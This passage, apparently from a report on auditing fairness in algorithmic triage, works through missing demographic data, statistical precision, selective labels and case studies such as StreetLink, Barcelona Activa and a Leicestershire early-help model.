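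The women's count has no equivalent for men, so it cannot establish what share of people sleeping rough are women. In the snapshot, that share is 15%. *Rough sleeping questionnaire 2025*, from the housing ministry (MHCLG), includes 151 women among 960 people who had slept rough in the past year, or 16%, but it covers only people whom interviewers reached. If an auditor took 15% as the true share, the invented charity would seem to serve more than their share of women, because women make up 30% of its cases.

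Entry rules can also keep a group out. One woman said in the survey that she avoided sleeping at night because it was unsafe. Outreach workers never saw her asleep, so they could not verify her as a rough sleeper, and she had to wait longer for a hostel place. A practitioner reported that 35 to 40% more women used one service after it relaxed its requirement for a CHAIN number.

Records can also be lost between referral and scoring. In *Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning*, Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues (2023) built a model for Leicestershire County Council from records of young people whom the council had assessed for early help, which is support for families whose difficulties are not serious enough for child protection. They removed about 1,600 of the 15,976 records because more than 30% of their values were missing. Children who had recently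 moved to the county plausibly had the least complete records. Another 23,420 young people had never been referred for assessment, and Lima Neto and colleagues acknowledge that some perhaps should have been.

### Who recorded the characteristic

A person's own answer is the best evidence of their ethnicity or gender identity. It also allows for answers that an official form may not offer. In the women's survey, 1% of respondents described themselves as non-binary and 2% had changed gender since birth, while the snapshot has only binary categories and "not known". But someone has to meet a person before asking them, so services collect self-reported data on the people they have already found.

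Staff records cover more people, but workers may fill in a form based on someone's appearance or copy an old entry. Strangers' descriptions are even less reliable. When a passer-by reports someone in a sleeping bag, the sex and age on the alert may be little more than guesses.

Random mistakes usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose strangers record 20% of the charity's women in need as men and 5% of its men in need as women, regardless of who gets a place. Recall then appears to be 33.1% for men and 21.8% for women, a gap of 11.3 points instead of the true 14.3. Mistakes related to selection can distort the gap more. If the 120 women recorded as men are all among those the model missed, and the men's records are correct, the apparent gap falls to 6.6 points. A charity can check its records by asking the people its teams meet, but this doesn't measure the error rate among people they never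 find.

#### Treating "unknown" as a group

Many auditors drop cases with no recorded sex or ethnicity. This is safe only if the missing entries are unrelated to what the audit measures, and in outreach they are often related. Suppose the charity's staff record sex reliably for everyone on the list, but among the people in need whom the model missed, they have it for 90% of the men and only half of the women. Dropping the unrecorded cases would then exclude a larger share of the missed women than of the missed men.

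| Recorded sex | In need | In need and on the list | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,308 | 480 | 36.7% |
| Women | 360 | 120 | 33.3% |
| Unknown | 332 | 0 | 0% |

Without the last row, the gap is 3.4 points and the ratio is 0.91, which most auditors would pass. The last row shows a problem but not which sex it affects. If all 332 were women, recall would be 19.4 points higher for men; if all were men, it would be 4.1 points higher for women. The auditor can publish this range without guessing anyone's sex, and narrow it by tracing a sample of the 332.

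### Inferring ethnicity from names and areas

Some agencies have no ethnicity data, and the law may restrict what they can hold. An auditor can instead infer people's ethnicity. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the ethnic make-up of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose 30% of people with a surname are Black and 70% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a particular neighbourhood. The odds of 30 to 70 become 90 to 70, so someone with that surname in that neighbourhood has about a 56% probability of being Black. If the auditor labels everyone above 50% as Black, about 44 of every 100 people with that surname in that neighbourhood will have the wrong label.

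The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reviews tests on mortgage data in which using inferred race tended to exaggerate the true disparity. The results also depended on the cut-off for assigning a race label.

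Using the probabilities as weights, instead of assigning labels, avoids the cut-off, but the auditor still has no data linking ethnicity to selection. The agency's file links names and areas to selection, and a census links names and areas to ethnicity. Weighting gives a single answer only if the auditor assumes that, among people with the same name and area, selection is unrelated to ethnicity. This rules out any unequal treatment by ethnicity among neighbours who share a name, which may be what the auditor is looking for.

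Kallus and colleagues instead work out every disparity that the two sources allow. Take an area with 100 cases, of which 40 belong to an ethnic minority and 30 get a place. The number of minority cases with a place could be anything from 0 to 30. The minority's selection rate is therefore between 0% and 75%, and everyone else's is between 50% and 0%. In general, if a share *g* of an area's cases belong to the group and a share *s* get a place, the share that do both lies between

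the larger of 0 and *g* + *s* − 1, and the smaller of *g* and *s*.

The auditor applies this to each combination of name and area and adds up the results. The bounds are tighter when the proxies predict ethnicity well. Suppose two areas have 100 cases each. In the first, 95 cases belong to the minority and 20 of the 100 cases get a place. In the second, 5 belong to the minority and 35 of the 100 get a place. Between 15 and 20 minority cases must have a place in the first area, and between 0 and 5 in the second. Overall, the minority's selection rate is 15 to 25% and everyone else's is 30 to 40%. The gap is between 5 and 25 percentage points, so the auditor can tell which group does worse without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

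Real proxies are usually weaker. Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' race, using county and income as proxies. The data had no surnames, so this was not a test of BISG. The bounds contained the true disparity each time, but were wide and included zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed them. More applications would not have helped much either, because sampling error was already small. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data was informative enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, a dosing model identified Asian patients less often than others.

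An outreach service will not have genetic data, and it may not have names or addresses either. Someone who reports a rough sleeper rarely knows the person's surname, and where a person sleeps is weak evidence of where they came from. Inferring demographics from names and addresses is more practical for tenants facing eviction, since court filings contain both. Even then, auditors should publish the bounds instead of a single figure.

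### How precisely a gap can be measured

Even with perfect records, a recall rate partly reflects chance. The charity knows what happened on last year's list, but an auditor wants to know whether the model tends to miss women, and another year's cases would have given slightly different figures. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a gap between recall rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, measured on *n*₁ and *n*₂ people in need, the usual approximation is

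(*r*₁ − *r*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*n*₁ + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)/*n*₂).

The gap of 14.3 percentage points between men (480 of 1,400 found) and women (120 of 600 found) has a 95% confidence interval of about 10.2 to 18.3 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

If the smaller group has only 20 people in need and the model finds 4 of them, recall is still 20% and the gap is still 14.3 points, but the interval runs from about −3.4 to 32.0 points. The group's recall could be anywhere from slightly higher than the men's to far lower. The formula is also unreliable with counts this small, because it treats the possible results as a symmetrical bell curve. An exact method, which uses the probability of each possible count, is better here and gives a range of about 6% to 44% for the group's own recall.

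In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose comparing selection rates with the bell-curve formula only if there are at least 30 selected and 30 unselected people both inside and outside the group. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts with a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the observed counts and simulates the range of plausible gaps. They tried their tests on income and reoffending data, with 20 random splits of each dataset. For one small group, a fixed rule that flagged any gap above 10 percentage points did so in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result every time. The fixed rule also missed a smaller but statistically clear gap in a large group.

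If a group is too small, no shortfall in its selection rate can be statistically significant. When a model leaves out 90% of all cases, as the charity's does, a group needs at least 35 members before a shortfall can be significant, even if none of them is selected. If 35 people each have a 10% chance of selection, all of them will miss out by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 35 times).

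Auditors should work out in advance how large a gap their data could reveal. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size if it exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in need required in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)) ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₂)².

Distinguishing 30% recall from 20% requires about 290 people in need per group, or about 1,450 cases per group at the charity's base rate of 20%. Where need is rarer, an audit requires many more cases. Only 70 tenants in Allegheny County's January 2019 cohort became homeless. Even if they were split evenly between two groups, an audit of that cohort alone could reliably detect only a recall gap of about 30 points or more, such as 22% against 52%.

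#### Pooling over time

The simplest way to enlarge a sample is to combine several years of data. A group with 100 people in need each year reaches 290 in about three years, but one with 20 takes more than fourteen, by which time the agency will probably have replaced the model. Pooling also assumes that the gap stays much the same. If it closes halfway through, the pooled figure will describe neither period, so auditors should show the yearly results as well. Some people also return every winter, and three records of one person contain less information than one record from each of three people. An interval that treats repeat records as independent will be too narrow.

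### Many groups and overlapping groups

A model can have equal recall for men and women, and for Black and white people, but unequal recall across combinations of race and gender. Suppose it finds 40% of the white women and Black men in need, but only 20% of the Black women and white men in need. If each of these four groups has the same number of people in need, recall is 30% for women, men, Black people and white people. Only comparing the four groups would reveal the gap.

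Such comparisons soon leave too few people in each group. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, so the charity's 2,000 people in need would average 33 per combination, about a ninth of the 290 needed to detect a gap of ten points. Some methods allow for small groups by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population, but Ferrara and colleagues point out that this gives the smallest groups the least protection.

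Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model has no real gaps and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives each test a threshold of 0.25%. This reduces statistical power, so distinguishing 30% from 20% takes about 550 people in need per group instead of 290. A sensible compromise is to name a few main comparisons beforehand and treat the rest as leads that need confirmation in new data.

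*Partial pooling* makes better use of data from small groups by moving each group's estimate towards the overall rate, with the largest adjustments for the smallest groups. Suppose overall recall is 34% and the method gives this average the weight of 20 people. If the model found 4 out of 20 people in one group, that group's estimate rises from 20% to (4 + 6.8) ÷ 40 = 27%, while a group with 120 found out of 600 stays at about 20%. In practice, the weight depends on how much the groups appear to differ from one another. Partial pooling reduces extreme estimates, but it can also make a small group with truly low recall look closer to average. Auditors should therefore publish the raw counts beside the adjusted rates.

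A test that finds no significant gap does not show that the groups are equal, because there may be too little data to tell. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a group unresolved and reporting its size, its interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. To support a claim of equality, the auditor should choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and check that the whole interval lies within it. If a group is too small for any of this, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests using other evidence, such as how the decision process works, which features the model uses and what staff do in practice.

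### The four-fifths benchmark

Many auditors apply the four-fifths rule instead of reporting intervals. Watkins and colleagues argue that computer scientists have mistaken a regulators' rule of thumb for a test of discrimination. In US courts, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that harms a protected group. Judges give more weight to significance tests, and even if a disparity is shown, an employer can still try to justify the practice.

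The version of the rule commonly used in fairness software also differs from the original. It divides a minority's rate by the majority's instead of the highest group's, so a model that neglected the majority would pass.

The benchmark also doesn't adjust for group size. In the invented group, where the team found 4 of 20 people, the recall ratio is 0.58, which clearly fails. If the team had found two more people, the ratio would be 0.88, which passes. But in a group of many thousands, a passing ratio of 0.85 can be a real shortfall affecting hundreds of people. The benchmark is a reasonable prompt to investigate, provided that auditors report the counts and the interval with it.

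### The Barcelona Activa audit

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city council's agency for matching jobseekers to vacancies, and shows how these problems combine in practice. The agency's analysts search a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and choose a shortlist for the employer. As in outreach, staff use software to pick a few people from a large pool. The data covers September 2017 to September 2022 and has about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

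The totals for men and women look balanced. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference is not significant. Against the local labour force, which is 47.6% women, they even did slightly better than expected. The shortlists are less even once the entries are split by type of job:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|
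| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Galdón-Clavell uses four-fifths as a benchmark and notes that EU and Spanish law have no equivalent number. The middle salary band fails this benchmark and the highest passes. Yet both gaps are highly significant (p < 0.001), so an agency that acted only on ratios below 0.8 would ignore a real disparity in its best-paid jobs. Galdón-Clavell rightly concludes that an audit of totals would have missed these gaps. However, the balanced totals are for hiring and the gaps are in shortlisting, so part of the contrast comes from comparing different stages as well as from splitting the data.

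Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women, the widest gap of any age group. Galdón-Clavell calls this a compounded disadvantage for older women. These women did do worse than men of their age, but the figures don't show that they did worse than younger women, because this age group had the highest shortlisting rate overall.

The most striking result, for non-binary candidates, is also the least certain. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates' entries, against 11.89% of men's, a ratio of 0.295. Only 10 of the 285 non-binary entries led to a shortlist, and Galdón-Clavell labels the finding indicative. If the entries were independent, an exact interval would put the rate between about 1.7% and 6.4%, still far below the men's. But each entry is a pairing, and one candidate can appear in several. If each candidate appeared in ten, the 285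 entries would represent fewer than 30 people, and one or two weak profiles could account for much of the gap.

The audit also found that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. This adds almost no evidence of bias, because forwarding was rare for everyone. Even at the 0.518% rate for Spanish candidates, a group of 285 entries would have no forwarded candidates about 23% of the time.

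No candidates aged 55 or over appear at any stage, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. A selection rate cannot be calculated for a group with no candidates. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the pool with the labour force. Older people may not have registered, employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. The agency needs to find out which, because a data-cleaning rule is easy to fix and would mean that the service itself had not excluded older people.

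Gender is missing from 24% of records and country of origin from 14.5%. It is hard to tell how much gender data is missing, because the audit's 497,000 entries include more than 240,000 each for men and women, which leaves few without a gender. The 24% may refer to candidates' profiles instead of entries. The audit does not report a shortlisting rate for people of unknown gender, which would have helped show whether leaving them out affects the result.

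The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so pooling the five years understates the gap at the start of the period and overstates it at the end. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would by itself have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's position relative to men's seems to have improved.

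### The early-help model in Leicestershire

Lima Neto and colleagues looked for bias in the early-help model by comparing false negative rates. They counted young people as in need if the council's triage staff had chosen them for early help. The model missed 19.1% of the girls in need and 15.5% of the boys in need. The difference was not significant (p = 0.08), and they concluded that the model was not biased by gender.

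The data does not support that conclusion, because the interval for the gap runs from about −0.4 to 7.6 points. The model might treat girls and boys alike, or it might miss girls considerably more often. The comparison used 577 girls and 846 boys. To detect a true gap of this size with 80% power, it would have needed about 1,700 of each.

The model's cut-off also makes gaps in recall look small. With recall of 83%, precision of 38% and a base rate of 33%, it must flag about 72% of everyone assessed. A team that can take on only one case in ten would use a much shorter list, and these figures give little information about who would be on it.

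They also compared five bands of neighbourhood deprivation, two at a time. In one pair, the model missed 21.6% in one band and 12.9% in the other, with a p-value of 0.006. Their stated rule treats any p-value below 0.05 as a sign of possible bias, but they concluded that there was none. A Bonferroni correction for the ten comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.005, which would narrowly support their conclusion, but they do not report using one.

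A companion model predicts which young people staff will refer to less intensive services, such as holiday activities. It missed 38% of those under seven and a half and 3% of those over twelve and a half, a gap too large to dispute. The published tests of the early-help model cover gender and deprivation but not age. The team also did not test the gender category "other", which made up 0.4% of the data. Probably only about half a dozen young people in this category needed early help, and the model missed a third of them.

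The analysis of ethnicity loses the most information. Because most ethnic groups were small, Lima Neto and colleagues reduced them to "white" and "not white", and reported that the model classified 48.65% and 51.53% of these groups correctly. The second category contains everyone the council had not recorded as white:

| Recorded ethnicity | Young people in the test data |
|---|---|
| White | 3,363 |
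| Asian | 170 |
| Mixed | 131 |
| Black | 58 |
| Other | 46 |
| Not stated or missing | 540 |

Of the 945 young people labelled "not white", 540 have no known ethnicity, and many of them may be white. The similar percentages could therefore hide a large gap. For example, if the model was right for 60% of the 540, it was right for only 40% of the 405 young people recorded as belonging to an ethnic minority. Even without the unknowns, the category would combine Asian, Black and mixed-heritage children, so a high accuracy rate for one group could hide a low rate for another. The percentages also measure overall accuracy rather than recall.

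Separate false negative rates for each group, with unknowns in their own row, would have been more informative, although some would have been very imprecise. If Black young people needed early help at the average rate, there were about 19 who needed it in the test data and about 51 in the full dataset, which covers more than three years. At that pace, the county would need almost twenty years to reach 290. To learn anything useful sooner, it would have to combine its data with other councils' data or have experienced staff review the individual cases.

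## Outcomes recorded only for the people who were referred

Lima Neto and colleagues tested the Leicestershire model against the choices of the council's triage staff. If staff wrongly turned a girl away and the model also passed her over, the test counted the model's decision as correct. Most outreach records have some version of this problem because their labels are selective or are poor proxies for need, and either fault can make a biased system look fair.

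### How missing outcomes hide a gap

So far, the invented charity has known who was in need among all its cases. Suppose it knew this only for the 1,000 people its teams visited. Its records would then contain 480 men and 120 women in need. Recall calculated from these records would be 100% for both sexes, because all of these people had been selected, no matter how many women in need the model had missed.

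Testing the model on records from before its launch avoids this circularity but can still mislead. Suppose staff picked last year's 1,000 referrals by hand, and the teams found 300 men and 60 women in need among them. The charity then runs its new model on last year's cases and checks how many of these 360 people the model would have listed.

| People in need | Men the model selects | Women the model selects | Women ÷ men |
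|---|---|---|---|
| Staff referred them, so the charity knows | 150 of 300 = 50% | 30 of 60 = 50% | 1.00 |
| Staff did not refer them | 330 of 1,100 = 30% | 90 of 540 = 16.7% | 0.56 |
| Everyone in need | 480 of 1,400 = 34.3% | 120 of 600 = 20% | 0.58 |

The charity can see only the top row, so it would report perfect equality. In this example, staff referred women only when their need was obvious from the file, and the model identifies obvious cases easily too. The women whom staff overlooked have thinner files, and the model misses most of them for the same reason. If the charity had taken cases in order of arrival, and arrival had nothing to do with need or sex, the people it visited would have been a fair sample, and the top row would have matched the bottom one apart from chance differences.

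### When the label measures something else

Now suppose the charity has recorded for every case whether the person used a shelter within 12 months, and the 1,400 men and 600 women are those who did. Another 300 women were in need but slept in cars or on night buses and never went to a shelter, so they are recorded as not in need. None of them is on the list. The model has found 120 of 900 women in need, so recall for women is 13.3%, not 20%, and the ratio to men's recall falls from 0.58 to 0.39.

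A better model would not reveal this error. If a new version found 206 of the 600 recorded women, its measured recall for women would match the men's 34.3% and it would pass the audit, even though its true recall for women would be 22.9%.

The best-known real example comes from US healthcare. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial model that selected patients for extra help with complex illnesses. They had the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital. The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital automatically put forward the 3% with the highest scores.

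The model did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. An auditor who compared its predictions only with actual costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on each Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, and the model correctly predicted this lower spending.

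Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. To estimate their share without this bias, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share to 46.5%. This simulation used patients' actual illnesses, so an agency should not expect a new label to match that result. When the researchers trained new models on different labels, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group under a cost label and 26.7% under a count of active chronic conditions. In later work with the model's developer, they found that a label combining cost and health reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%.

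Even the count of chronic conditions is a proxy, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. People with poor access to care may be sicker than their records show.

### The StreetLink study

StreetLink's records had both faults. Wilde, Chen and colleagues built two models from these records with Homeless Link, the charity that then ran the platform in England and Wales with St Mungo's. They describe the models in *A recommendation and risk classification system for connecting rough sleepers*, released as a preprint in 2020 and published in 2021.

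At the time, volunteers read most alerts and decided which to refer to local outreach providers, of which there were more than 300. They looked for an accessible location away from the "hotspots" that teams visit anyway, signs that the person had bedded down, and a description good enough to find them. In winter, up to 1,000 alerts could arrive in a day. The journalist Sonia Elks reported that sorting them could take several days, by which time many people had moved on.

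Between 2012 and 2019, StreetLink received 281,000 alerts. Volunteers referred 170,000 of them, and outreach teams found a person in 39,000 cases. StreetLink did not refer the other 111,000 alerts, about 40%, so they have no search result.

StreetLink used 24 different outcome codes, which Wilde and colleagues converted into two labels. These are some of the conversions:

| Recorded outcome | Did StreetLink refer the alert? | Did the team find the person? |
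|---|---|---|
| Person found | Yes | Yes |
| Person not found | Yes | No |
| Outreach provider did not respond | Yes | Unknown |
| Not enough information | No | Unknown |

The third row shows a different gap. *Evaluation of the StreetLink project* (Moisl, Albanese and colleagues, 2018) found that some local authorities did not answer StreetLink's requests for outcomes. If people from one ethnic group were concentrated in those areas, their outcomes would be missing even when StreetLink had referred them.

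#### Two models and their test results

The first model predicted whether volunteers would refer an alert. The second predicted whether a team would find the person within a week of a referral, so it could learn only from alerts that volunteers had referred. Both were random forests of 10,000 decision trees, and the researchers created 270 input variables, including the weather, the number of words in each description and the local provider's record of finding people.

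Wilde and colleagues used data from December 2017 onwards, because StreetLink changed how it collected data that month. To imitate real use, they trained the models on the first month and tested them on the second, then trained on the first two and tested on the third, and so on up to February 2019. They left a week between the training and test data so the models learned only from outcomes StreetLink would already have had.

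They report two success rates for the second model. *Precision* leaves out alerts with unknown outcomes. The *found rate* divides the number of people found by the length of the list, so it treats every unknown as a failure. The table gives averages across the test months, with counts calculated from the published rates. The last column shows the result under the opposite assumption, that a team would have found the person in every unknown case.

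| Alerts on the list | Found | Not found | Unknown | Precision | Found rate | Rate if all unknowns were found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 | 16 | 30 | 78% | 54% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 361 | 220 | 419 | 62% | 36% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 626 | 504 | 870 | 55% | 31% | 75% |

Over the same months, teams found a person for 26.5% of the alerts that volunteers referred, with monthly rates between 23.7% and 30.7%. Wilde and colleagues estimated that the model would improve this rate by at least 15%, which would mean finding over 350 more people a month at the busiest time of winter. A 15% relative increase would raise the rate from about 26.5% to 30.5%. The true improvement could be larger, because the model's list included many alerts that nobody had followed up.

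But the comparison is a little unfair to the volunteers. The Alan Turing Institute's code notes for the project, *Improving Systems for Connecting Rough Sleepers to Services Through Prioritisation of Alerts*, explain that StreetLink sometimes referred alerts with imperfect information because it preferred a wasted search to a missed person, so the volunteers were not trying to maximise the found rate. Nobody went out to search as part of the test either, so it could not show how many more people would be found if teams followed the model's list.

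#### What the two scores revealed about women

Wilde and colleagues plotted each month's alerts by their scores from the two models and looked for alerts that the first model rated unlikely to be referred by volunteers but the second rated likely to succeed. In February 2019, roughly 20% of alerts fell in this group. Women made up a larger share of this group than of any other part of the plot.

This suggests that volunteers were passing over women whom teams could have found. Wilde and colleagues link the result to evidence that women sleeping rough hide for safety. Hiding would explain why few people report women, but it does not readily explain this pattern, because people who hide should be hard to find and the model predicted that teams would find these women. A more direct explanation is that alerts about women less often mentioned the signs volunteers looked for, such as evidence that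 the person had bedded down.

The result is suggestive but needs checking, because the second model was used to make predictions about women whom volunteers had rejected. Its training data on women came only from alerts that volunteers had referred. Volunteers may have had good reasons for the rejections that the model could not detect. Some of the alerts were duplicates, and others may have gone unreferred because the service was overwhelmed that month. Outreach teams could have settled the question by following up a sample of the unreferred alerts.

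Strangers guessed the age and sex on many of the alerts. The group with high scores on both models contained more alerts whose senders could not tell the person's age or sex, possibly because the person was asleep under covers. Some of these people may have been women, so the plot may understate how many women the volunteers referred.

#### What the study left open

Wilde and colleagues say their checks found little bias in the chosen models apart from the patterns described. They did not publish recall, precision or found rates by gender or age group. The project's code includes the database queries for these checks, but outsiders cannot reproduce the results without StreetLink's data. Age and gender were the only demographic fields in that data, so the researchers could not have tested for ethnic bias directly.

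The larger problem is the label, because the people who are easiest to find may not be those most in need. Moisl and colleagues found that when people reported themselves to StreetLink, teams were less likely to find them than when someone else made the report, but the service was more likely to move them into accommodation. Ranking alerts by the chance of finding someone could therefore give lower priority to alerts from the people who stand to gain most.

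### What became of the tool

It is unclear whether StreetLink ever used the models. An undated article in Sifted, a technology news site, said the tool was not yet in use and was due to start in London within months. In 2021 Wilde and colleagues wrote that deployment was under way and that randomised trials would follow over a year or more. Data Science for Social Good, the fellowship behind the project, has a page about it called *Improving outcomes for rough sleepers in the UK*, but the page contains no results from a trial or live use.

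In December 2022 the housing ministry, then called the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities (DLUHC), invited bids to run a new version of StreetLink. The specification, DLUHC's *Provision of a Public-Facing Digital Service to Support the End Rough Sleeping*, required the service to filter out unhelpful alerts automatically based on each local authority's needs, with manual checks where automation was unsuitable. It allowed bidders to discard the old systems and did not mention the 2019 models. The ministry awarded the contract to Home Connections, a non-profit software company, on 17 May 2023, according to Find Tender's *Provision of a Public-Focused Digital Service*.

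Home Connections rebuilt the service with the design company Unboxed and launched it at the end of September 2023. The 2019 models had most likely fallen out of use by then, if StreetLink ever adopted them. StreetLink may have run a short pilot before the rebuild.

StreetLink now sends each alert to the local authority or outreach service for the area and offers the sender an update within 10 working days. In London, St Mungo's runs a phone line for people sleeping rough themselves. Home Connections (2025) reports that 323 local authorities work with the platform and that alerts for many London boroughs go into the CHAIN database. The company lists "Integrated AI" and "Automated Triage" among the features of its products in general, which is weak evidence that StreetLink uses them. Its feature list for the platform, *Rough Sleeper Case Management*, includes search tools, maps and reports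 but no ranking model.

An automated filter needs an audit as much as a ranking does, because it can remove alerts about one group more often than another. The ministry's specification required the supplier to report how many alerts the filter removed and to collect data on outcomes and regional differences, but it did not require results by sex, age or ethnicity. Those results would be hard to produce because the sender describes the person in free text. Unboxed also found that describing someone's skin colour or gender could make senders uncomfortable.

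The specification also kept the old measure of success, the share of alerts that lead to a person being found. The target was 25%, and the previous app achieved 21%. Unboxed reports more than 100,000 alerts since the relaunch and 16,000 people connected with support. If both numbers cover the same period, at most 16 people were connected with support for every 100 alerts, although "connected with support" may be a stricter test than "found".

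### Comparing several labels and counting need elsewhere

The easiest remedy is to repeat the audit with several labels. An outreach service might use "person found", "accepted help" and "moved into accommodation", and calculate recall for each group under each label. The ministry's specification adds another useful measure, the share of alerts that lead to someone whom local services did not already know. If a model has equal recall for men and women on "person found" but much lower recall for women on "moved into accommodation", it misses a larger share of the women whom the service could have housed than of the men.

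This comparison relies on the labels having different weaknesses. All the labels just mentioned depend on a visit, so using them together does not help with people whom nobody visited.

Estimating need from outside the agency's records can fill part of that gap. One method, *capture–recapture*, compares two lists of the same population. Suppose an independent survey meets 150 women in need in the charity's area, and 100 of them are among the 600 women whom the charity has recorded as in need. The charity's records then seem to cover two thirds of the women in need, so the estimated total is

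600 × 150 ÷ 100 = 900.

This would reveal the 300 missing women without identifying them. The calculation assumes that the population stays the same between the two counts, that staff match names correctly, and that women in the charity's records are no more likely than others to meet the survey team. The last assumption often fails. If the survey team goes to the same places as the charity's outreach workers, the overlap might be 120 women, and the estimate would fall to 750. Women who avoid all services would still be missing.

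### Calculating best and worst cases

An auditor can also calculate how much the missing outcomes could affect recall. Suppose the charity knows only that its teams found 480 men and 120 women in need among the people on the list, and knows nothing about the 6,200 men and 2,800 women left off. If none of those left off is in need, recall is 100% for both sexes, and if all of them are, it is 7.2% for men and 4.1% for women. These bounds require no assumptions, but they are too wide to be useful.

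A plausible assumption narrows the ranges. If caseworkers are confident that 10% to 20% of the men left off the list are in need, and 10% to 20% of the women, then recall is between 27.9% and 43.6% for men and between 17.6% and 30% for women. These ranges still overlap slightly, so recall could be equal for the two groups.

A better approach is to work out when the model's recall would be equal for both groups. For the charity, this would happen only if the rate of need among unselected women were 55% of the rate among unselected men. If the women's rate is higher than that, the model does worse for women. The auditor therefore only needs to judge whether unselected men could plausibly be 1.8 times as likely to be in need as unselected women, which doesn't require knowing how many people were missed. If local surveys suggest that the rates are similar, the charity has good grounds to act.

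### Referring a few cases at random

To replace these assumptions with evidence, the agency has to visit some people whom the model would leave out. The charity could do this in four steps:

1. Keep 950 of its 1,000 places for the highest-ranked cases and set aside 50.
2. Draw 25 men and 25 women at random from everyone else.
3. Send teams out as usual, without telling them which cases are random, and record the results.
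4. Multiply each group's rate of need by the number of people in that group who were left off, and use the total to calculate recall.

Suppose that after several lists the teams have visited 200 unselected men and 200 unselected women and found 30 of the men and 34 of the women in need. Allowing for sampling error in these rates, recall is between about 28% and 44% for men and between 16% and 27% for women, so the ranges no longer overlap. The results would also give the next version of the model training examples that earlier staff decisions had not filtered.

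This method assumes that teams search as hard for the random cases as for the others, and that a visit can show whether someone needs help. A person sleeping rough whom the team cannot find may still need help. A random draw also cannot include people who never became cases.

Reaching 400 visits also takes time, because at 50 visits per list the charity needs eight lists. A charity that draws up a list each month could finish within a year, but one with an annual list would have to reserve more places or pool results with similar charities.

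The ethical objection is that the charity would knowingly give places to people who are less likely to need them. About half of those ranked between 501 and 1,000 are in need, compared with 16% of those left off the list. Replacing the last 50 people on the list with 50 chosen at random from those left off would therefore reach about 8 people in need instead of up to 25. As many as 17 people in need per list might miss a visit, without having agreed to it, so that the charity could check its model.

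An unchecked ranking also causes some people to miss visits, and they can be from the same group year after year. If the charity's gap is real, raising women's recall to the men's level would reach 86 more women per list. Random places also give people whom the model always ranks low their only chance of a visit. Services already accept some searches that are likely to fail, as StreetLink did when it referred alerts with imperfect information.

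This reply is convincing only if the charity collects enough cases to answer the question and will act on the answer. If it set aside only five places a year, a few people would miss a visit and the charity would learn almost nothing. It should also exempt emergencies from the draw, so that no one in immediate danger loses a place. Using spare capacity would also mean that fewer people miss a visit. StreetLink's volunteers referred 8,867 alerts in January 2019 but only 1,972 in June 2018, so a similar service might have room for extra searches in summer. The results might not hold in winter, though, when different people are on the streets.

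Random referral of this kind tests how the service selects people. Unlike some trials of the help itself, it does not withhold help from anyone a team meets.

### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Some services already have a source of evidence because their reviewers differ in how readily they refer people. Suppose alerts are randomly assigned to two volunteers, and each receives 500 about women and 500 about men.

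| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women referred | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Women found | 100 | 60 | 40 (20% of the extra referrals) |
| Men referred | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Men found | 100 | 90 | 10 (10% of the extra referrals) |

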